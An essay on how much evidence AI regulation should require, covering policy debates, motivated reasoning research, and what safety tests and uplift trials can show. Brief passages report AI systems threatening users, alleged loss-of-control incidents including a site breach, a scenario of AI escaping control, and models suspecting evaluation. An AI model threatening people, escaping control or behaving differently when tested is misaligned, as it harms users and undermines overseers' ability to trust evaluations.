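Besides further research, the academics favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of the most capable ones, and called for a way to report harm after release. They also proposed that experts agree in advance which policies should follow from which discoveries. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared this last idea to "if-then" commitments, under which a company must add certain protections if tests show that its model has a certain dangerous ability. It argued for setting this up early, because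 a law might take two years to pass after a model had shown such an ability.

Transparency rules often cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Even for these rules, Bommasani and colleagues wanted more rigorous studies of where to set the threshold.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

The machine learning researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that legislators who wait for strong evidence will overlook some risks, because the evidence they see depends on what companies disclose, what researchers can easily measure and who pays for the research.

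Casper and colleagues give Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of selective disclosure. The chatbot threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court.

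Measurement can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. Subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with different groups is harder to detect and often survives that training. A legislator who saw only the results of the easy test would think developers had solved the problem.

On funding, Casper and colleagues criticized the 2024 statement itself for listing only the academics' universities, when five of the seventeen also had ties to companies that AI laws might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had other affiliations but didn't name them. The criticism is fair, since readers would have wanted to know about these ties, but it doesn't show that the argument for a high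 standard is wrong.

Skewed evidence may not always hide risk. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) makes much the same case as Casper and colleagues, but mentions the cynical explanation that some AI executives stress the dangers of their own products because it makes their companies look like the only ones able to manage those dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI disaster are too high because worried people are more likely to make them. If the evidence could be skewed in either direction, legislators should be less sure of any estimate of the risk, but they have no general reason to raise their estimates.

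### When ignorance is a reason to act

Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may build or release, while a process rule governs how they work and what they document. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules can supply the missing knowledge.

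Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for AI regulation. Governments could, for example, make developers register their most capable models, assess the models' risks, let outsiders assess those risks too, describe their security measures and report serious incidents. None of this requires deciding beforehand which hazards are real. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen goals and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

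The distinction is useful, but "process rule" covers some very different duties. Two of the duties that the European Commission wanted to cut from the AI Act were process rules, and the Commission estimated that one, the AI literacy duty, cost companies 1,500 times as much as the other, the duty to register exempted systems.

The literacy duty also tells regulators almost nothing about risk. Somebody might defend it on other grounds, but not by saying that we know too little about AI. That argument supports only rules that produce information, and only if the information could change a decision. Suppose a reporting duty costs $3 million. If it exposes a real hazard that the government would otherwise have missed, the government can adopt the safeguard from the earlier example and come out $190 million ahead. The duty is then worth having if the chance of this happening is above

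3/190, or about 1.6 percent.

If nobody at the agency reads the reports, the chance is zero, however little anyone knows about the hazard.

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that their fifteen goals would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Those promises reduce both the burden and the benefit that the rules would add. Most of the gain would come from companies that made no such promise or would break theirs. Transformer suggested that many companies might break their promises, and pointed to reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests.

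A process rule can also work like a ban. American drug law requires companies to run trials, and a company that can't afford them can't sell its drug. If an AI law required an outside assessment before every release and there were only a few qualified assessors, developers might wait months to be assessed. Supporters of that rule would have to weigh the harm from delay as carefully as they would for a substantive rule.

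Another worry is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it would be because the information those rules produced had persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from such information. This is a good answer if the information is balanced, but an incident database records the harm that AI models do, and nobody files a report about a useful product that a company delayed or dropped. This is the same bias towards what is easy to measure, but here it favours regulation. Legislators could correct some of it by having developers report delays and compliance costs along with incidents.

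### Where the two sides came closer

Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 statement, was also a lead writer of the California report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Bommasani and colleagues justified the report's use of evidence beyond observed harm by pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and nobody has a similar theory of what future AI models will do. But it is still a valid reply to people who want to wait for a disaster before acting.

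The California report also shows a change on thresholds. It calls them imperfect but often necessary and recommends that governments keep them easy to update, rather than asking for more studies before drawing a line. Casper and colleagues had defended thresholds for process rules on similar grounds, arguing that a misplaced threshold would merely make some companies do more paperwork than intended.

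In July 2025 all seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement published a longer article with three others who had worked on the California report. They now recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, give legal protection to outsiders who test models in good faith, and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing. They also disclosed their ties to companies.

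The article didn't repeat the demand for a high standard of evidence, but it still recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk and prefer measures supported by good evidence. By then the two groups agreed on most process rules. They had not settled how much evidence a substantive rule needs, and neither had proposed a way to calculate it.

Bommasani and Casper then both helped write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, prepared for the United Nations and published in July 2026, similarly warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

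The dilemma is milder for a cheap rule that produces evidence, since a government can adopt it early, learn from it and repeal it if it proves useless. But there isn't much evidence for these rules either. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that current ways of managing AI risk work in practice, which they attribute partly to the lack of incident reporting. So a legislator who demanded strong proof before requiring incident reports would be asking for evidence that only the reports could provide.

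### What commenters send to regulators

Businesses often call for evidence-based policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) examined how much evidence businesses supply in their own comments to American federal agencies. The researchers searched the government's official journal for terms such as "large language model" and found 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) that dealt closely with AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report.

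These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and attachments such as news articles. This left 2,664.

They then used a language model to pick out the commenters' citations, whether given as links, footnotes or entries in a reference list. They tested the model on 101 documents they had marked by hand. About four fifths of the citations it picked out were correct, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of those they had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, a second language model and manual checks.

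Longer comments cite more, so Tran and colleagues compared commenters at equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times. Their model implies the following:

| Who commented | Citations in a comment of typical length | Ratio to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
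| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

The differences among the last four groups were not statistically significant. The gap between universities and businesses was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

A count of citations doesn't measure their quality. Tran and colleagues did not check whether each source supported the claim it was attached to, and a comment that cites two sound studies can be more useful than one that cites twenty blog posts. Websites were the largest category, which can range from technical reports to advertisements. A company may also have no outside source to cite when it describes its own products or costs.

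Tran and colleagues write that the low count for businesses "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Their data don't quite show this, because they didn't check whether the companies that cited little were the ones making those calls, or record whether a comment supported or opposed regulation. Many companies also belong to trade associations, which cited more than the companies did, and some may leave citing evidence to their association.

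The study counts against one theory of regulatory capture, that companies bury regulators in technical material only the companies understand. Businesses cited fewer sources of every kind than universities or civil society groups did, and Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone give industry control. They also found no reliable difference between businesses and other organisations in how much they cited their own material, although earlier work on food companies had led them to expect more self-citation from businesses. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 percent of the self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

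Industry can still influence regulators through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, none of which the study measured. The study also couldn't show whether any citation changed a regulator's mind.

### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on medical research. They asked readers to imagine a health policy conference of more than 10,000 people, with tobacco companies funding both the conference and many of its speakers. They were alluding to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

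The comparison holds fairly well for funding. Hiscott reports that at a handful of prestigious universities, 88 percent of AI faculty and 97 percent of ethics faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This measure counts a professor who once had a summer job at Google the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on Google's money. It shows how common financial ties to these companies are, but showing that the money changes conclusions would require comparing the findings of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question.

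Many AI researchers build the technology, so it is unsurprising that the companies selling it employ and fund them, much as oil companies fund petroleum engineering. The figure for ethics faculty is more worrying because part of their job is to judge what those companies do.

Control of data is a stronger parallel, and AI companies may have more control than tobacco companies did. Doctors could count lung cancer deaths among smokers without asking a cigarette maker, but nobody outside an AI company can test a model before release unless the company allows it. The terms of use for released models also often forbid the probing that safety research requires. This is a good reason to put the burden of production on developers, even if they have behaved honestly.

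The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the state of the evidence. By 1964 researchers had measured how much more often smokers died of lung cancer than nonsmokers, and the difference was enormous. No such measurements exist for an AI-assisted biological attack or a permanent loss of control over AI, and much of the argument is about whether these will happen at all. Someone who doubts a forecast about AI may therefore just be weighing weak evidence differently, rather than rejecting a large body of measurements as people who doubted the danger of cigarettes did in 1970.

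Casper and colleagues blur this difference with a quiz. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking beside the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other House members opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but the doctor wanted "reasonably positive evidence" a year after the Surgeon General's committee had provided it, while the evidence for mass casualties from AI was thin in 2024. Whether such words are an excuse or a fair description depends on the evidence available at the time.

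AI companies have also behaved differently in public from tobacco companies, which denied for decades that their product killed people. Several AI developers warn about the dangers of their own products and publish the results of some safety tests. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues discuss tobacco and oil companies at length but say they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives. They add that only time will show whether AI companies keep their public promises.

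Exxon's climate projections are a closer parallel to frontier AI risk than smoking deaths are. Like forecasts of AI risk, they predicted harm that had mostly not happened yet, and they were made by people inside the industry that would cause it. Outsiders had good reason to want to see the projections even before anyone knew they were accurate. They have the same reason to want to see an AI company's internal tests, whatever the results.

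Some frontier risks are no longer just forecasts. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These are allegations, and a list of incidents is far weaker evidence than decades of death records. But lawsuits eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew, and this one may reveal internal records that a reporting duty could have given regulators much sooner.

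## When people demand more proof from one side, and how to tell

In most policy disputes, internal records never become public, so outsiders usually have to judge a demand for evidence without knowing what the person making it believes.

People are most likely to demand more proof from one side when a safeguard's costs fall on one organised group, when that group also holds the evidence and saves money by delaying, and when the safeguard is easier to remove than to adopt. People also do this without any strategy, because they check conclusions they dislike more closely than ones they like.

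### When asking for more proof pays

Suppose a rule would cost a company $10 million a year, and its lawyers can press the regulator for another study at a cost of $500,000. If the request might delay the rule by a year, it is worth making whenever the chance of success is above

$500,000/$10,000,000, or 5 percent.

This calculation doesn't include the hazard, so managers who privately think the rule is needed save as much from the delay as managers who think it is pointless. The people the rule would protect rarely have the same reason to respond. If the delay harms a million people by $20 each, together they lose twice what the company saves, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $20.

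Demanding more proof also helps a company that holds the evidence. If nobody else can test its AI model before release, it can truthfully say that outsiders have proved nothing. A company also gains more from delay when the next government can easily remove the rule, as President Trump did with President Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, because a company that delays a rule until the election may never have to comply.

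The same incentives can lead people to ask for too little evidence for a safeguard. An advocacy group doesn't pay to comply with the rules it proposes, and it may raise more money by sounding certain. Companies that have already paid to comply may defend a bad rule because it burdens their competitors, as some textile companies did over cotton dust.

### How people judge unwelcome evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general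 preference for one method couldn't explain how the students rated the studies.

Supporters of the death penalty rated a study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points better conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8, than a study that found none. Opponents rated the study that found no effect 1.8 points better conducted. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

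People can also ask for more evidence without finding fault with what they have. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In one, participants put saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants for whom no change meant bad news waited much longer before accepting the result.

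That may have been partly reasonable. Few people have a dangerous deficiency, so a positive result is more likely to be wrong than a negative one. But this explains the other experiment less well. Participants turned over cards with damning information about a student until they felt able to judge the student's intelligence. They stopped sooner if they disliked the student than if they liked the student, although likeable people are not known to be more intelligent.

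*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found similar habits in two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and they spent a few seconds longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's. Some students' views became more extreme, especially the views of those who knew most about politics or already had strong opinions.

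Later research supports the finding of biased ratings more strongly than the claim that evidence polarizes people. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the Stanford procedure online with 118 people and got similar ratings, with gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. But they point out that the original experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixed evidence. The students also estimated how much their own opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication that measured opinions before and after found polarization, although Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that it happens infrequently.

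In the three main experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned almost 4,000 people to see different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. People shown two studies that found the death penalty deters crime believed in deterrence more than people shown two that found no deterrence, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was similar among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. These are averages, so a few people may have moved away from the evidence. The gun control evidence, which participants saw about ten days after a mass shooting, hardly changed anyone's views.

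As *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) points out, most experiments of this sort also compare people who already disagree, and those people differ in more than the belief being studied. For instance, supporters of the death penalty might know different facts about crime than opponents do.

People seem to give unwelcome evidence less weight but still learn something from it. In policy, this discounting can do more damage, because officials sometimes have to decide whether a study is good enough to count at all, and a study they exclude can't change their views even slightly.

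### What each party cites

Legislators and their advisers choose their own sources, as the students in Taber and Lodge's experiments did. Alexander Furnas and Dashun Wang studied documents from congressional committees between 1995 and 2021 and from 121 American think tanks. According to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*, these documents cited nearly 200,000 scientific papers, and only 6.7 percent of those papers were cited by both Republicans and Democrats.

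That figure exaggerates the division. The documents contained about 425,000 citations, or just over two per paper. Many papers were therefore probably cited only once, so both parties could not have cited them. Republicans also cite science less often, which leaves fewer chances for both parties to cite the same paper. Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in committees and five times as often in think tanks.

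In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026), Furnas and Wang found that papers cited by both parties were concentrated in monetary policy and healthcare, and notably absent from climate, inequality, and race and gender. This doesn't show that either party read the other's sources and rejected them. But legislators who see only the papers their own side cites can sincerely believe that the other side has no good evidence.

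### Checking a demand without reading minds

Listeners can ask four questions about anyone who demands evidence or offers it. The answer to each can be no for a good reason:

| Question | A good reason for the answer to be no |
|---|---|
| Would the speaker accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion? | A mistake in one direction would be much worse |
| Has the speaker said what evidence would be enough, and kept to it? | New information exposed a flaw in the old standard |
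| Does the speaker support collecting that evidence? | The study would cost more than its result could be worth |
| Has the speaker given evidence for any claim about costs that the demand relies on? | The decision would be the same at any plausible cost |

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the phrase "isolated demands for rigor" for strict standards that people apply only to claims they dislike. Suppose a legislator dismisses a survey of AI researchers about the risk of disaster because it records only opinions, then quotes a survey of founders who say they would leave the state if a bill passed. Both surveys record opinions about the future, so the legislator should treat both as weak evidence or explain why one deserves more weight.

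Contradictory objections are a similar warning sign. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) found that readers offended by a finding were more likely to endorse contradictory complaints about it, such as that it was both preposterous and old news. They were also more likely to complain that samples were too small while holding that anecdotes are more informative than data.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006, originally for arguments about enhancing human intelligence. Under the test, someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would also be bad, should explain why the present level is the best one. For example, if a law gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, someone who opposes both 10 days and 20 might reply that any change is costly, or that legislators chose 15 after careful study.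 Without a reason like these, they may simply be attached to the status quo.

Someone who would rather have no reporting duty passes this test easily, because they would welcome a longer deadline. A better test for them is whether their evidence would be enough to justify repealing the duty if it already existed, and whether they would accept equally good evidence as a reason to adopt it.

Saying what evidence would be enough is useful only if other people can tell when that standard has been met. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a danger left plenty of room for argument about whether the evidence was good enough. A clearer standard would name a study and a result, such as beginners with an AI model completing a laboratory task twice as often as beginners with only the internet. Supporting research also means little if the research avoids the disputed question,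 as much tobacco-funded work did, or if no result could change the supporter's mind.

A speaker who fails these tests is inconsistent, but the speaker's conclusion may still be true. The drivers in the town brought no study to the council, but they may have been right that the speed limit did nothing. The legislator with two surveys could become consistent by accepting or rejecting both, and neither change would make an AI disaster more or less likely. The inconsistency is still a reason to read the surveys instead of relying on the legislator's summary.

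### A critic of SB 1047 and two warnings about AI

In her 2024 letter against SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren rightly wanted researchers to collect evidence by developing standard tests for dangerous models, but she didn't say which test results would justify the bill's duties. She also asked for scientific evidence of mass casualties while offering much weaker evidence for her own predictions about the bill's effects. Her demand for proof was therefore uneven, though her criticism of the evidence was fair.

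Safety advocates face a similar charge. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and escape human control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published later that year, argues for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both works rely on narrative instead of evidence.

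The post's best example is a parable from the book. A king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many try anyway. The critic took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which companies would go bankrupt trying to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI safe. Because the parable fits opposite conclusions so easily, it is not evidence for either.

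Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35 percent.

A disaster could happen in more than one way, so it can be more probable than any single scenario that describes it. A scenario is useful for showing how a harm could come about, but people then have to check it against evidence.

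*AI 2027* also includes numerical forecasts. The critic compares them to local politicians' budgets for a railway, which are optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether the politicians want it built. Models with many uncertain assumptions can easily be biased in this way. However, *AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, so readers can see which ones fail.

The book is harder to check. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI which behaves well while it is weak may not do so once it is powerful, so good behaviour in today's tests can't reassure them. They may be right, but they need to say what evidence would reassure them. A worldwide halt would also mean losing medicines and other benefits, and its supporters need evidence about the size of that loss, just as opponents of SB 1047 needed evidence about lost startups.

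The charge that the book is entirely narrative goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue directly that developers train models without knowing what goals the training produces, and readers can assess that claim without the parables. One commenter on the post similarly pointed out that forecasts of rapid AI progress draw on benchmarks and other measurements. These measurements are evidence, though possibly weak. The critic objected that progress on coding tests was no evidence of progress in other fields, but that objection is weaker at the end of 2026, after a year of rapid progress in many of them.

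The critic is more consistent than many participants in this debate. In the post, he or she accepts cheap preparation for AI emergencies on little evidence and asks for more before drastic action, as the break-even formula suggests. In the comments, the critic supports further research and asks for good, replicated studies. But another commenter noticed that the critic faults *AI 2027*'s models for lacking academic consensus while citing only two blog posts against them.

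The two sides also disagreed about what to do with weak evidence. The critic preferred to fund causes with better evidence. A commenter replied that better evidence for a cause doesn't mean it does more good, and suggested discounting uncertain estimates instead of ignoring them. The commenter thought many AI safety advocates failed to apply this discount. If a weak study estimates a programme's benefit at 100, and studies of that kind have usually overstated benefits fourfold, the discounted estimate is 25, which is still higher than another programme's well-measured benefit of 20.

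## What a clean safety test shows

A developer that has tested a model and found nothing can truthfully say there is no evidence of harm. How strongly that result suggests the model is safe depends on whether the test would have found the harm. If the town's school road has a serious crash once in ten years, about 90 percent of years will pass without one, so a year without a crash is almost no evidence that the road is safe. The engineer also counted near misses, which happen often enough to reveal a danger within a year.

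### How far a pass should lower the estimate

Suppose that before any testing there is a 10 percent chance that a model poses some hazard. A harmless model passes the test 95 percent of the time, and the test catches a real hazard 60 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are hazardous, and 40 of those pass. The other 900 are harmless, and 855 of those pass. The chance that a model is hazardous after passing is therefore

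40/(40 + 855), or about 4.5 percent.

If the test catches only 20 percent of real hazards, 80 hazardous models pass along with 855 safe ones, so the chance that a passing model is hazardous is 80/(80 + 855), or about 8.6 percent. In the running example, a government should adopt the safeguard if that chance is above 6 percent and remove it if the chance is below 4 percent. A pass on this weaker test therefore still supports adopting the safeguard, while a pass on the better test leaves current rules in place.

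| Share of real hazards the test catches | Chance of a hazard after a pass | What the pass supports | Chance of a hazard after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | Adopting the safeguard | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | Keeping current rules | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | Removing the safeguard | 67% |

With these figures, a pass justifies removing a rule only if the test catches at least about 64 percent of real hazards. Anyone who cites a pass as a reason to do so therefore needs some evidence of what the test can catch.

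A second test helps only if it can catch hazards the first one misses. If two tests each catch 60 percent of hazards and miss the rest for unrelated reasons, passing both lowers the chance of a hazard to about 2 percent. If they miss the same hazards, perhaps because both cover only written answers, passing the second test adds no evidence of safety.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula for this. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

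(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That may still be too high. A model that answers 10 million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day at that rate, and a tester who wanted to limit the rate to one in a million would need 3 million clean trials.

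The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester runs 50 prompts 60 times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way. The 3,000 results then provide little more information than 50 trials would, so the limit is about 6 percent.

The rule does not hold if real use differs from the test. If 1 percent of real requests are of a kind the tester never tried, and the model fails on a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2 percent. That is twice the supposed limit, and more trials of the old kind would not reveal it. People who want to misuse a model also look for requests on which it fails, so their requests will produce failures more often than a random sample would.

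Users can also change what a model is able to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan and use outside tools. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes its model's behaviour.

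### What trials with people can detect

The most direct test of biological risk is a human uplift trial, in which researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

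Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. This does not prove that the models were no help, because so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would succeed without a model and 40 percent with one. They calculated afterwards that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

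Those figures can be used in the earlier calculation. If the hazard has a prior probability of 10 percent, a result with no significant difference lowers it to about 7 percent when the hazard is a model that doubles a novice's odds, and to about 3 percent when the hazard is a model that triples them. In the running example, 7 percent supports adopting the safeguard and 3 percent supports removing it, so people need to agree on how much help counts as a hazard before they argue about what the trial found.

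The trial also gave evidence of how much models might help, beyond a pass or a failure. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but modest help seems more likely than none.

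The trial could understate the risk from today's models. It used models from mid-2025, and 40 percent of the people who had access to them never uploaded a picture. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. But Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

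Most trials are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. If a model raised the share of people who succeed from 10 to 40 percent, two groups of ten would show a statistically significant difference only about 29 percent of the time. Anthropic's graders scored written plans in detail, which can reveal smaller differences than counting successes, but a plan is further from a working weapon.

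The AI developer Reflection describes another small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company compared Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, to help estimate Beam's marginal risk. The participants only wrote plans, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection sensibly treated the trial as just one piece of evidence.

### What developers and outside testers can see

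Developers also ask experts to judge their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes experts who tried to plan biological or chemical attacks with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. No expert considered it comparable to a world-leading specialist.

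A small panel can easily miss a disagreement among experts. If a fifth of all qualified experts would have given the model the top rating, a panel of three would still have about a 51 percent chance of including none of them. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but held this judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had called its judgement on an earlier model, Mythos 5, much less clear than its previous judgements.

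Anthropic took one useful precaution against misleading passes. A model that refuses a dangerous request can look incapable of fulfilling it, so Anthropic ran several of the tests on a version without the usual safety training, though that version still refused occasionally.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's similar verdict on the next model but asks what result would have changed it. He also doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility of sudden changes as models grow. A long series of passes by smaller models is therefore weaker evidence about the next model than a similar record would be for a product that changes little between versions.

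Outside testers could check these judgements, but they usually see less than the developer does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on what testers can do with a model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Testers can often only send the model requests and read its answers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

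Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Poor access can also cause false alarms if testers can't rerun a worrying result. But longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the results apply to a version nobody will use.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It mainly asked whether the model would greatly speed up Anthropic's own AI research. METR drafted a summary (METR, 2026), which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. METR said that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic met the thresholds in its policies, and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. Citing this evaluation as general proof of safety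 therefore goes beyond what METR claimed.

Better access doesn't always give the public more to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors, which is a fair concern. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they relied on redacted evidence. This disclosure is much better than an unexplained verdict, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine.

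Testing is also becoming harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### When an alarming result means little

A failed test can also mislead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In a laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success. The two results don't contradict each other, because the laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. But answering questions on a screen takes different skills from keeping cells alive, so the first result alone doesn't show that novices would do far better in a laboratory.

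To weigh an alarming result, we have to know how often a harmless model would produce one. Suppose a model that helps attackers would get an alarming score 95 percent of the time, and a harmless model would get one 80 percent of the time. An alarming score would then raise the estimated probability that the model helps attackers from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. If a harmless model would get such a score just 5 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to about 68 percent.

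Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It applies the protections meant for a model that could anyway, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also plans to drop a test in which models design DNA, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. The automatic grading can approve designs that would not work and reject others that might work, so the test can produce false alarms and miss real hazards.

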